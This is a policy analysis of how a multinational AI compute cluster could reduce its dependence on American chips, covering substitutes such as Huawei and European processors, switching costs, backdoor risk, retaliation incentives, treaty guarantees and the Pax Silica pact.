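Hart estimates that Huawei's Ascend 910C has 60–70% of an Nvidia H100's performance when running language models. It has about one-seventh of the speed of the newer Nvidia B300 in a low-precision number format. By that rough measure, replacing 10,000 B300s would take about 70,000 of Huawei's chips, plus the electricity and buildings to run them.

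Huawei is trying to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. The Straits Times (2026) reported in *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* that Huawei will soon be able to link up to 100,000 chips in one cluster. It plans to release the Ascend 960 in 2027 and the 970 in 2028, doubling computing power with each generation. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the training version of the 960 will arrive three quarters earlier than planned, but that Huawei admits it cannot meet demand.

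Huawei recently raised the price of its Ascend 950DT chip by 60%, citing tight supplies of components. The AI company DeepSeek still plans to install at least 160,000 of the chips in a data centre in Inner Mongolia.

DeepSeek will use those chips to run its models, not to train them. The Straits Times reports that DeepSeek and other leading Chinese laboratories still train largely on Nvidia's chips. So after about six years of American restrictions, China, with its huge home market and strong state support, has found a substitute for running AI models at scale but not yet for most frontier training.

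Huawei's substitute chips have also depended on foreign inputs. In October 2025, the research firm TechInsights reported finding processors made by TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK hynix in samples of the Ascend 910C it had taken apart. Huawei now designs its own memory but has disclosed little about who makes it. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* lists other foreign inputs that China can still obtain, including some chipmaking equipment, materials, open-source technology and advanced chips under licence.

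A group of US allies would start with some advantages over China. They could buy ASML's best machines and Korean memory, and ask Samsung to make their chips. But they would lose much of this advantage if the United States used its product rules against them as it has against China. They would also find it harder than Beijing does to make companies buy an inferior domestic product.

The United States can also weaken a substitute for its chips by resuming sales, as it could in China under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which made H200 sales possible. If a European accelerator began to threaten Nvidia, a generous new American supply agreement could draw away its customers just before it became useful. To keep a second supplier in business, the owners would have to commit to buying from it even when American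 chips were cheaper.

### Europe's processors

The European Union has funded the development of its own processor since 2018 through the European Processor Initiative, a group of companies and research centres. The French company SiPearl designed the initiative's main product, Rhea1, and sent the finished design to TSMC in July 2025, years later than first planned. JUPITER's designers reserved a small part of the machine for Rhea1.

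Rhea1 is a general-purpose processor, the kind that sits beside accelerators in a server, so it would not replace Nvidia's accelerators. It also relies on TSMC's factories, high-bandwidth memory and technology from the British company Arm, so it gives Europe a design but not an independent supply chain.

A newer programme, DARE, is closer to what a cluster would need. It began in March 2025 with €240 million and aims to produce three chips, including one for running AI models. The chips use RISC-V, a set of basic processor instructions that anyone can use without a licence. RISC-V would remove the dependence on Arm, but DARE's designers would still need design software and an advanced foundry.

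The EU is spending far more on data centres than on alternatives to the chips inside them. Brookings reported that the European Commission opened a tender in July 2026 for up to seven AI "gigafactories", with up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion expected from private investors. DARE's budget is less than 1% of the combined total. Unless the tender reserves some purchases for European accelerators, most of the money for chips will probably go to American companies.

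European factories will not close the gap soon either. TSMC and three European partners are building a plant in Dresden for more than €10 billion, but it will make older generations of chips, mainly for cars and industry. Intel abandoned plans for a more advanced €30 billion plant in Magdeburg in July 2025. In April 2025, the EU's auditors reported a forecast that Europe would have 11.7% of the world chip market in 2030, far below its 20% target.

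### The time and cost of switching

TSMC announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there about four and a half years later, in late 2024, even though it already knew how to make the chips. The company later planned to spend more than $65 billion on three factories at the site, or over $20 billion each. Harithas puts 3-nanometre production there in 2027–28.

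Other projects have gone worse. In February 2025, Intel postponed the opening of the first factory at its $100 billion Ohio site from 2025 to 2030 or 2031. Rapidus has never made advanced chips commercially, and it expects to need about 5 trillion yen (roughly $30 billion) before it can mass-produce chips.

If rivals' computing power kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would grow more than 70-fold in four and a half years, the time the first Arizona factory took. A new factory could therefore protect only a later generation of the cluster. The owners would need existing suppliers for the current one.

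Switching to another available accelerator is much faster, but the software must be adapted too. Most engineers write AI programs in general frameworks that work on several makes of chip, but the slowest calculations often use code that specialists have tuned for Nvidia's CUDA software. The new chip may also exchange data with other chips differently, so a program that works on eight chips can fail on 10,000.

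The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a successful run, even with help from Huawei's engineers. It went back to Nvidia's chips for training. The failure reflects the limits of Huawei's chips as well as the difficulty of switching, since Google trains its Gemini models on its own accelerators without Nvidia's.

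An operator can also run several makes of chip together. Anthropic serves its Claude models on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. But in August and September 2025, three overlapping faults made some of Claude's answers worse, and one of the faults came from software for Google's chips. Anthropic took weeks to diagnose the faults, partly because they produced different symptoms on different hardware.

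No good public figure exists for the cost of moving a frontier project to another make of accelerator. If the move took 200 engineers a full year at $500,000 each, it would cost $100 million, or 4% of the price of a cluster with 100,000 accelerators at $25,000 each. The delay could matter more, because rivals' computing power would grow by about 60% if the move held up training for six months. The owners would do better to keep their software working on both makes from the start and accept the permanent extra work.

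### Mixed hardware and backdoors

Buying a second make of chip would help the owners check the first by repeating some of its work, though rounding differences would limit how closely the results could be compared. It would also reduce how much of the cluster a single backdoor could stop.

Suppose each of two designers has an independent 5% chance of having hidden a backdoor that can stop its chips. If the owners buy from only one designer, there is a 5% chance that the whole cluster could be stopped. If they buy half their chips from each, the chance of losing everything falls to 0.25%, but the chance that at least one half has a backdoor rises to 9.75%. The expected loss stays at 5% of the cluster. For owners who need some working machines in an emergency, the much lower chance of losing everything is well worth the higher chance of losing half.

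Buying from two suppliers is a bad trade-off if the owners mainly fear spying. A secret model that runs on both makes of chip is exposed if either has a backdoor that can steal it, so the risk nearly doubles. The owners could reduce this risk by keeping their most valuable models on one make and using the other for less sensitive work, but they would then lose some of the protection against a shutdown.

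Hardware from two suppliers may also share the part that contains the backdoor. TSMC could have made both suppliers' accelerators, and both kinds of server may use a management processor from ASPEED, a Taiwanese company that dominates that market. These parts matter because an attacker can alter a model's weights through the server's other processors, as Eclypsium demonstrated. To avoid sharing parts, owners would have to trace the suppliers of the network cards, management processors and firmware as well as the accelerators.

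A new supplier also gives another government a way to interrupt deliveries, and may add another set of firmware keys that could be misused. The added risk is smaller if the supplier is from a country that already controls another essential input than if it is from a new country. South Korea, for example, already makes most high-bandwidth memory, so it could disrupt Nvidia's supply even if the owners never bought a Korean accelerator.

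### Partial independence

No plausible group of owners could replace every American input soon, and trying might leave them with a weaker cluster for years. Brookings argues that middle powers should keep buying from American suppliers while seeking enough capacity and choice to prevent dependence from becoming "subordination". Harithas similarly sees chip security as something for allies to coordinate on, not a race for national self-sufficiency.

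For a joint cluster, the most realistic version would be a reserve for services the members could not do without. Suppose these services need 5% of a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, and the best alternative chip is 65% as fast as the main one at the same price. The owners would need about 7,700 of the alternative chips, which would cost $190 million. One advanced chip factory would cost about 100 times as much.

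The reserve would not keep the project at the frontier, but substitutes have come closest to Nvidia in running finished models. The owners could also choose chips below the performance levels in the American rules for advanced computing, which would reduce the legal risk but require more chips. Brookings recommends investing in chips designed for running models and in smaller, specialised models that need less hardware.

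The case for going further is that a small reserve protects services but leaves the United States in control of the project's growth. To bargain over frontier training, a coalition would need large-scale production that did not require an American licence. China has pursued this for years and still falls short. Other governments would have to accept similar costs with no guarantee that their companies would use the chips.

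Even a modest attempt to diversify could provoke a reaction from Washington. Brookings expects that it might attach conditions to GPU licences or use its security relationships to discourage countries from taking part. Brookings cites a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August 2026, which said that countries could not combine membership of Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on AI supply chains, with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The State Department may never have sent the letter, and its immediate target was a Chinese-led organisation. But the wording could also cover a European or Japanese plan to buy fewer American chips, so the owners would be wise to secure a second supplier before announcing that they want to reduce their dependence.

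## Can treaties and mutual dependence restrain the supplier?

A cluster's owners will probably need American chips for years, even if they develop a second source. They can still try to deter the United States from cutting off the supply. For that they would need either a way to retaliate or a penalty that the United States had agreed to before any dispute began.

### Giving each other something to lose

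*Credible Commitments* (Williamson, 1983) explains how trading partners can make promises believable by exchanging "hostages", things that each would lose by cheating the other. It contrasts these mutual commitments, which support an alliance, with threats, which one side makes to gain an advantage. Commitments and threats both usually accompany specialised investments that are hard to reverse.

Owners who build data centres around Nvidia's chips have already given the United States a hostage. To balance it, the United States would have to expose something of its own. Suppose it would gain *G* by cutting off its partners and lose *H* if they retaliated, and *p* is the chance that they would. The threat of retaliation deters it only if:

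p × H > G

If the United States stood to gain $20 billion and its partners could retaliate by inflicting a $100 billion loss, it would hold back only if it thought the chance of retaliation was above 20%.

One objection to Williamson's argument is that a hostage deters only if its holder would find it rational to harm the hostage when the time came. Retaliation costs the partners money too. They would have a reason to retaliate if it might restart deliveries or discourage a second cut-off, but the United States could safely ignore the threat if carrying it out would hurt the partners more than doing without chips.

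A hostage works best when it is valuable only to the party that gives it, because a holder who would profit from keeping it may invent a breach. If the United States deposited $10 billion that its partners could keep after a missed delivery, they might be tempted to treat an ordinary delay as a violation. Forfeiting the money to a neutral body instead would remove that temptation, but the partners would then get no compensation.

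### What the other members could threaten

Forethought lists threats that other democracies could use to bring the United States into a joint project. Countries in the chip supply chain could withhold accelerators, lithography machines or other equipment, or supply China instead. Governments could ban their citizens from working on American AI projects, close their markets to American AI, or start a rival programme, an "Airbus for AGI". At the extreme, some could threaten cyberattacks, strikes on data centres or war.

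Forethought argues that these threats might not need to be very credible to persuade the United States to join, because it would give up little by joining a project it mostly controls. Deterring a cut-off would take a more credible threat, because a government that stopped deliveries in a crisis would presumably think it had a great deal to gain. Forethought also argues that countries that expect AGI soon, and fear losing all power, may take risks that look absurd today. This argument applies better to a cut-off.

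Most of the listed threats are still hard to believe between allies. Democracies would struggle to enforce a work ban on researchers who already live in California, and closing a market to American AI would deprive local companies of the best models. The supply threats are more serious, and the table gives rough estimates of how quickly each would work.

| Country | What it could withhold | When the United States would feel it | How the United States could respond |
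|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Lithography machines, parts and maintenance | Months for parts; a year or more for new machines | Withhold the light sources made in San Diego |
| Japan | Photoresist (the light-sensitive coating for wafers) and other materials | Weeks to months, as stocks run out | Tariffs and pressure on the military alliance |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | Weeks to months | Buy more from Micron; withhold chipmaking tools |
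| Taiwan | Finished processors and packaging | Weeks | Reduce military support; use the Arizona factories |

The Netherlands would probably suffer before the United States did. Existing ASML machines would run until they needed parts, but ASML would soon have trouble building new ones without American light sources. To disrupt Nvidia's supply, the Dutch would also have to stop servicing the machines at TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, and that would hurt every country that buys advanced chips.

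South Korea could act faster, since Nvidia cannot finish an accelerator without high-bandwidth memory and Micron has only 18% of the market. But Bernstein estimates that SK hynix and Samsung sold about $16 billion of this memory in the third quarter of 2026, so stopping all sales would cost them nearly $180 million a day. South Korea also relies on American troops to deter North Korea.

The United States could wait longer than its partners, because its companies already own most of the world's AI computing power. But a Korean embargo would be so effective because it would stop much of the rivals' growth. Owners who had already lost their deliveries would also have less to lose by stopping everyone else's. Chinese companies would keep building, and that danger to both sides may be the best reason to expect restraint.

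China has shown that a counter-threat can work. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for several rare earths and the magnets made from them, and some carmakers ran short within weeks. In the deal that followed, China agreed to approve exports and the United States lifted its restrictions on chip design software. But unlike China, the cluster's other members depend on the United States for their defence.

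### Would they act together?

Each member would prefer another to retaliate first and take the punishment. Suppose any one of *n* countries could force the United States to back down. Success is worth *b* to each of them, and acting costs *c*. Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma. If the countries decide separately, and each acts just often enough to leave the others indifferent between acting and waiting, the chance that nobody acts is:

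(c / b)^(n / (n − 1))

If retaliating costs a country half of what success is worth to it, the chance that no country retaliates is 25% with two countries, 35% with three and 40% with four. Adding members that control chokepoints can therefore make retaliation less likely, unless the members agree beforehand who will retaliate and how the others will share the cost.

The European Union's Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, allows countermeasures such as export restrictions, and no single member state can veto them. Japan and South Korea are outside it, and they have recently used supply restrictions against each other. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened licensing for three chipmaking materials, two of which South Korea bought almost entirely from Japanese firms. Korean factories kept running and developed other sources, and Japan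 lifted the restrictions in March 2023.

Washington can also deal with the suppliers one at a time. According to Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*, Washington prioritizes bilateral relations with key European countries, starting with the Netherlands because of ASML, and Europe's lack of a common chip policy weakens its bargaining power. *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* (Reiners, 2026) warns that ASML could face renewed American pressure to cut its sales to China. So far, ASML's position has brought the Netherlands at least as much pressure as influence.

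### Taiwan's position

Taiwan could do the most damage, but it would endanger itself by trying. It relies on American weapons, and on the possibility of American help, to deter a Chinese attack. Stopping chip exports to the United States would anger its main protector and weaken one of the American reasons for defending it. TSMC would also lose most of its revenue, about three-quarters of which comes from North American customers.

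Taiwan has used chips as leverage against a country that plays no part in its defence. In September 2025 it announced restrictions on chip exports to South Africa, which wanted to move Taiwan's representative office out of the capital. It suspended them two days later.

A war could cut off the chip supply even if no one chose to use it as leverage. Taiwan imports more than 90% of its energy and has had storage for only about 11 days of natural gas, its main fuel for electricity. A Chinese blockade could therefore stop the chip factories without damaging them. The remaining advanced factories would be mostly in South Korea and the United States, which would make the other members more dependent on Washington.

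No treaty could replace the lost chips, but the members could agree in advance how to divide the rest. The countries that founded the International Energy Agency did this for oil in 1974, after the Arab embargo. They promised to hold reserves and share supplies in a severe shortage. Without a similar rule for chips, the US government would probably serve American buyers first.

Forethought left Taiwan out of the founders so that China might join. The draft treaty invites both to join later, Taiwan as "Chinese Taipei". Until Taiwan joined, the maker of nearly all the project's accelerators would have made no promise to the project and would have no equity to lose. The members could offer it a separate contract, with a share of the profits in return for guaranteed deliveries. China might object to that too, though probably less than to a Taiwanese vote.

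### Promises made in advance

Forethought's draft treaty gives members the "ability to purchase frontier chips", but sets no quantity, price or delivery date. The promise also conflicts with Forethought's offer to give the United States priority access to advanced chips. In a shortage, the US government could take what it wanted and maintain that the other members were still free to buy. A firmer guarantee would limit any percentage cut in the cluster's deliveries to the cut American customers face. If Nvidia's deliveries to American customers fell by 20%, for example, its deliveries to the cluster could fall by no more than 20%.

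A contract with Nvidia would not be enough to guarantee chip supply, because the US Defense Production Act lets the government make companies fill its priority orders first and shields them from damages if they break other contracts as a result. The US government itself would have to guarantee supply by treaty, and even then a later act of Congress could override the treaty in American courts.

The United States could also grant export licences in advance for several years of chips and spare parts, but it can withdraw them. Samsung and SK hynix had permission to bring American equipment into their Chinese factories without a licence for each shipment. In August 2025 the Commerce Department withdrew that permission with 120 days' notice, and later offered annual licences instead. A treaty could require longer notice. With a year's notice and normal deliveries in the meantime, the cluster would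 keep its full relative size for that year, giving the owners time to negotiate or find other chips.

Placing Nvidia's technical materials with a third party would help the owners keep existing machines working. Companies that buy essential software often ask the supplier to deposit the source code with an outside agent, who releases it if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops providing support. Nvidia could similarly deposit its firmware code, repair manuals and testing tools. The agent would need to check that the deposited code matched the firmware on the chips. The owners would also need a way to sign repairs, such as the shared keys described earlier. Releasing technical data to foreigners counts as an export under American law, so the United States would have to license the release at the start.

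An agent could also hold spare parts, which would be useful if the members did not trust one another to share them. A deposited chip layout would be much less useful, because a foundry willing to use it would need months to start production and the chips would still fall under the American product rules.

Penalties in votes or equity would give the United States something to lose inside the project, but they would have to be large. If companies bought the 23% of equity on which they get no votes, the United States would hold 52 points and all other countries combined would hold 25. To end the US majority, a penalty would have to cancel 27 of its points or transfer 13.5 of them to the other countries.

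The United States could also block the penalty. Under the draft treaty, enforcement is a major decision that needs two-thirds of the votes. To prevent this, the treaty would have to exclude the accused member from that vote, give the decision to arbitrators, or apply the penalty automatically when deliveries were, say, 90 days late. None of these measures would deter a government that expected to control superintelligence alone, because losing its dividends would matter little to it.

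### A bank for nuclear fuel

Countries with nuclear reactors have faced a similar dependence, because only a few states enrich uranium. Owning part of a supplier did not secure Iran's supply. In the 1970s Iran acquired an indirect 10% stake in Eurodif, a French-led enrichment company, and lent $1 billion towards its plant. After the 1979 revolution the new government cancelled Iran's orders, and when it later asked for uranium, France refused.

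The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, owns a fuel bank of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan. Its board approved the bank in 2010, and the first uranium arrived in 2019. Donors gave $150 million, a third of it from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. The bank can hold 90 tonnes, about enough to fill one large reactor.

A country can buy fuel from the bank if political or other exceptional circumstances have interrupted its supply, it cannot get fuel elsewhere, and it is meeting its inspection commitments. The IAEA's director general applies criteria that the board set in advance, so the supplier that cut the country off has no veto over the sale. The buyer pays the market price, which lets the IAEA refill the bank.

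Chips are much less suitable for a bank than uranium, because a stockpile of accelerators soon becomes outdated. Uranium keeps for decades, and a reactor needs new fuel only every year or two. The members could instead promise one another computing time. If a member that used 5% of the cluster lost its own supply, the others could make up the loss by each giving up about 5% of their share. This would work if only one member were cut off, but not if the United States cut off every site outside its territory.

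Some developing countries suspected that the fuel bank would become an excuse to deny them enrichment technology of their own. A chip guarantee could raise the same suspicion, because it would weaken the case for funding a rival to Nvidia.

### Urenco and the sealed centrifuge

Urenco, a European uranium enrichment company, is a closer model for a joint AI project. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany created it under a 1970 treaty that pooled their work on centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. The British and Dutch governments each own a third, and two German utilities own the rest. A committee of the three governments supervises the company and decides unanimously. Each country also has a plant on its soil, so none of them can easily cut off the others.

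A separate company, owned jointly by Urenco and Orano of France, makes the centrifuges. It has also equipped plants in France and New Mexico on "black box" terms, meaning the operators run the machines without access to their design. The United States has thus accepted sealed foreign machines in an important industry, along with treaty limits on using the uranium they enrich in weapons. The cluster's owners would have accelerators on much the same terms, and the United States' partners could cite this precedent when they ask for assurances of their own.

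Urenco's founders shared their designs because each had something to contribute. Britain and Canada have no comparable accelerator design to trade, although the Dutch, Japanese and Koreans could offer access to other steps of the supply chain. Sharing also exposed the designs to theft. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, who worked for a Dutch subcontractor, stole centrifuge designs and used them in Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme. American officials could cite his case if the members asked Nvidia to open its designs. Requiring unanimity also lets one partner obstruct the rest, as happened at Urenco in 1978, when the Dutch parliament objected to enriching uranium for Brazil.

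### The security exception

A member that lost its supply might try to use trade law. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main treaty on trade in goods, generally forbids governments from restricting exports through quotas or licences. But Article XXI allows a country to take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security, including in wartime or another international emergency.

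Countries have disagreed about whether anyone else may judge such a claim. In 2019 a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel ruled in a case between Ukraine and Russia that panels could review whether an emergency existed. In 2022 other panels rejected the American argument that national security justified its tariffs on steel and aluminium. The United States refused to accept those rulings and appealed to the WTO's appeals body, which had stopped working in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges. The rulings therefore never took effect.

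The United States would have a stronger security case for accelerators than for steel, because accelerators have obvious military uses. It would insist on a similar exception in any treaty for a joint cluster. The other members might do better to accept the exception and attach consequences to its use. The United States could stop deliveries whenever it believed its security was at stake, but doing so would automatically release the deposited firmware and trigger compensation. The other members would need to prove only that deliveries had stopped, not that the American reason was false.

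### Pax Silica

The nearest existing agreement is Pax Silica, a pact on AI supply chains that the United States launched on 12 December 2025, and it contains none of these mechanisms. ITIF's *Pax Silica Timeline* (2026) counts seven signatories at the launch and 25 by August 2026. The European Union joined in June, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), and Brussels Report named the Netherlands and Germany among the countries that joined with it. Taiwan takes part without signing, according to the Lowy Institute's *Australia brings more than a quarry to Pax Silica*.

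In *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, 2025), members say they will "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. They also intend to cooperate on investment screening, unfair trade practices and the protection of sensitive technology. The declaration sets no quantities or penalties and has no procedure for settling disputes.

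The Australian text of Pax Silica calls for reducing "excessive dependencies", while the version in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* has "coercive dependencies" and refers to "countries or entities of concern". The Australian wording is more useful to America's partners because reliance on Nvidia could count as excessive, even if nobody in Washington would call it coercive.

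France was among the strongest critics of the pact before the EU joined. Euronews' *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'* (2026) reported that France described it as an attempt to colonise Europe and said it was incompatible with the EU's plans to rely less on foreign technology. France and other governments also asked whether the pact would limit Europe's freedom to set its own rules on exports and foreign investment. Germany, Italy and the Netherlands supported joining. The Commission replied that the declaration was not legally binding and would not interfere with the EU's decisions, and later said that such international cooperation would contribute to the EU's technological sovereignty.

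The Commission is right that the declaration is not legally binding, but that also means the EU has no enforceable claim to American chips. Any informal obligations may fall mainly on the EU. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* that American officials called signing the declaration "a commitment" in a draft letter to partner countries, which Reuters reported. Jacob Helberg, the American official who led the initiative, has argued that "digital sovereignty" causes countries to invest in duplicate technology. A second source of accelerators is such a duplicate, so France had good reason to worry, although "colonise" overstates what a non-binding text can do.

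The United States has since tried to make the pact more substantial. On 15 November 2026, the US and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, which covers protecting sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) reports that the declaration also recognises the problem of economic coercion and proposes five working groups, including one on supply chain cooperation. Three days before the signing, Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported that EU countries objected to vague definitions and risks to their regulatory autonomy.

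Japan, South Korea, Britain and Australia signed Pax Silica, while the EU, Germany, the Netherlands, Canada and New Zealand did not. A working group on supply could draft the guarantee that the agreement lacks, but only some of the countries with the most leverage over chipmaking have signed.
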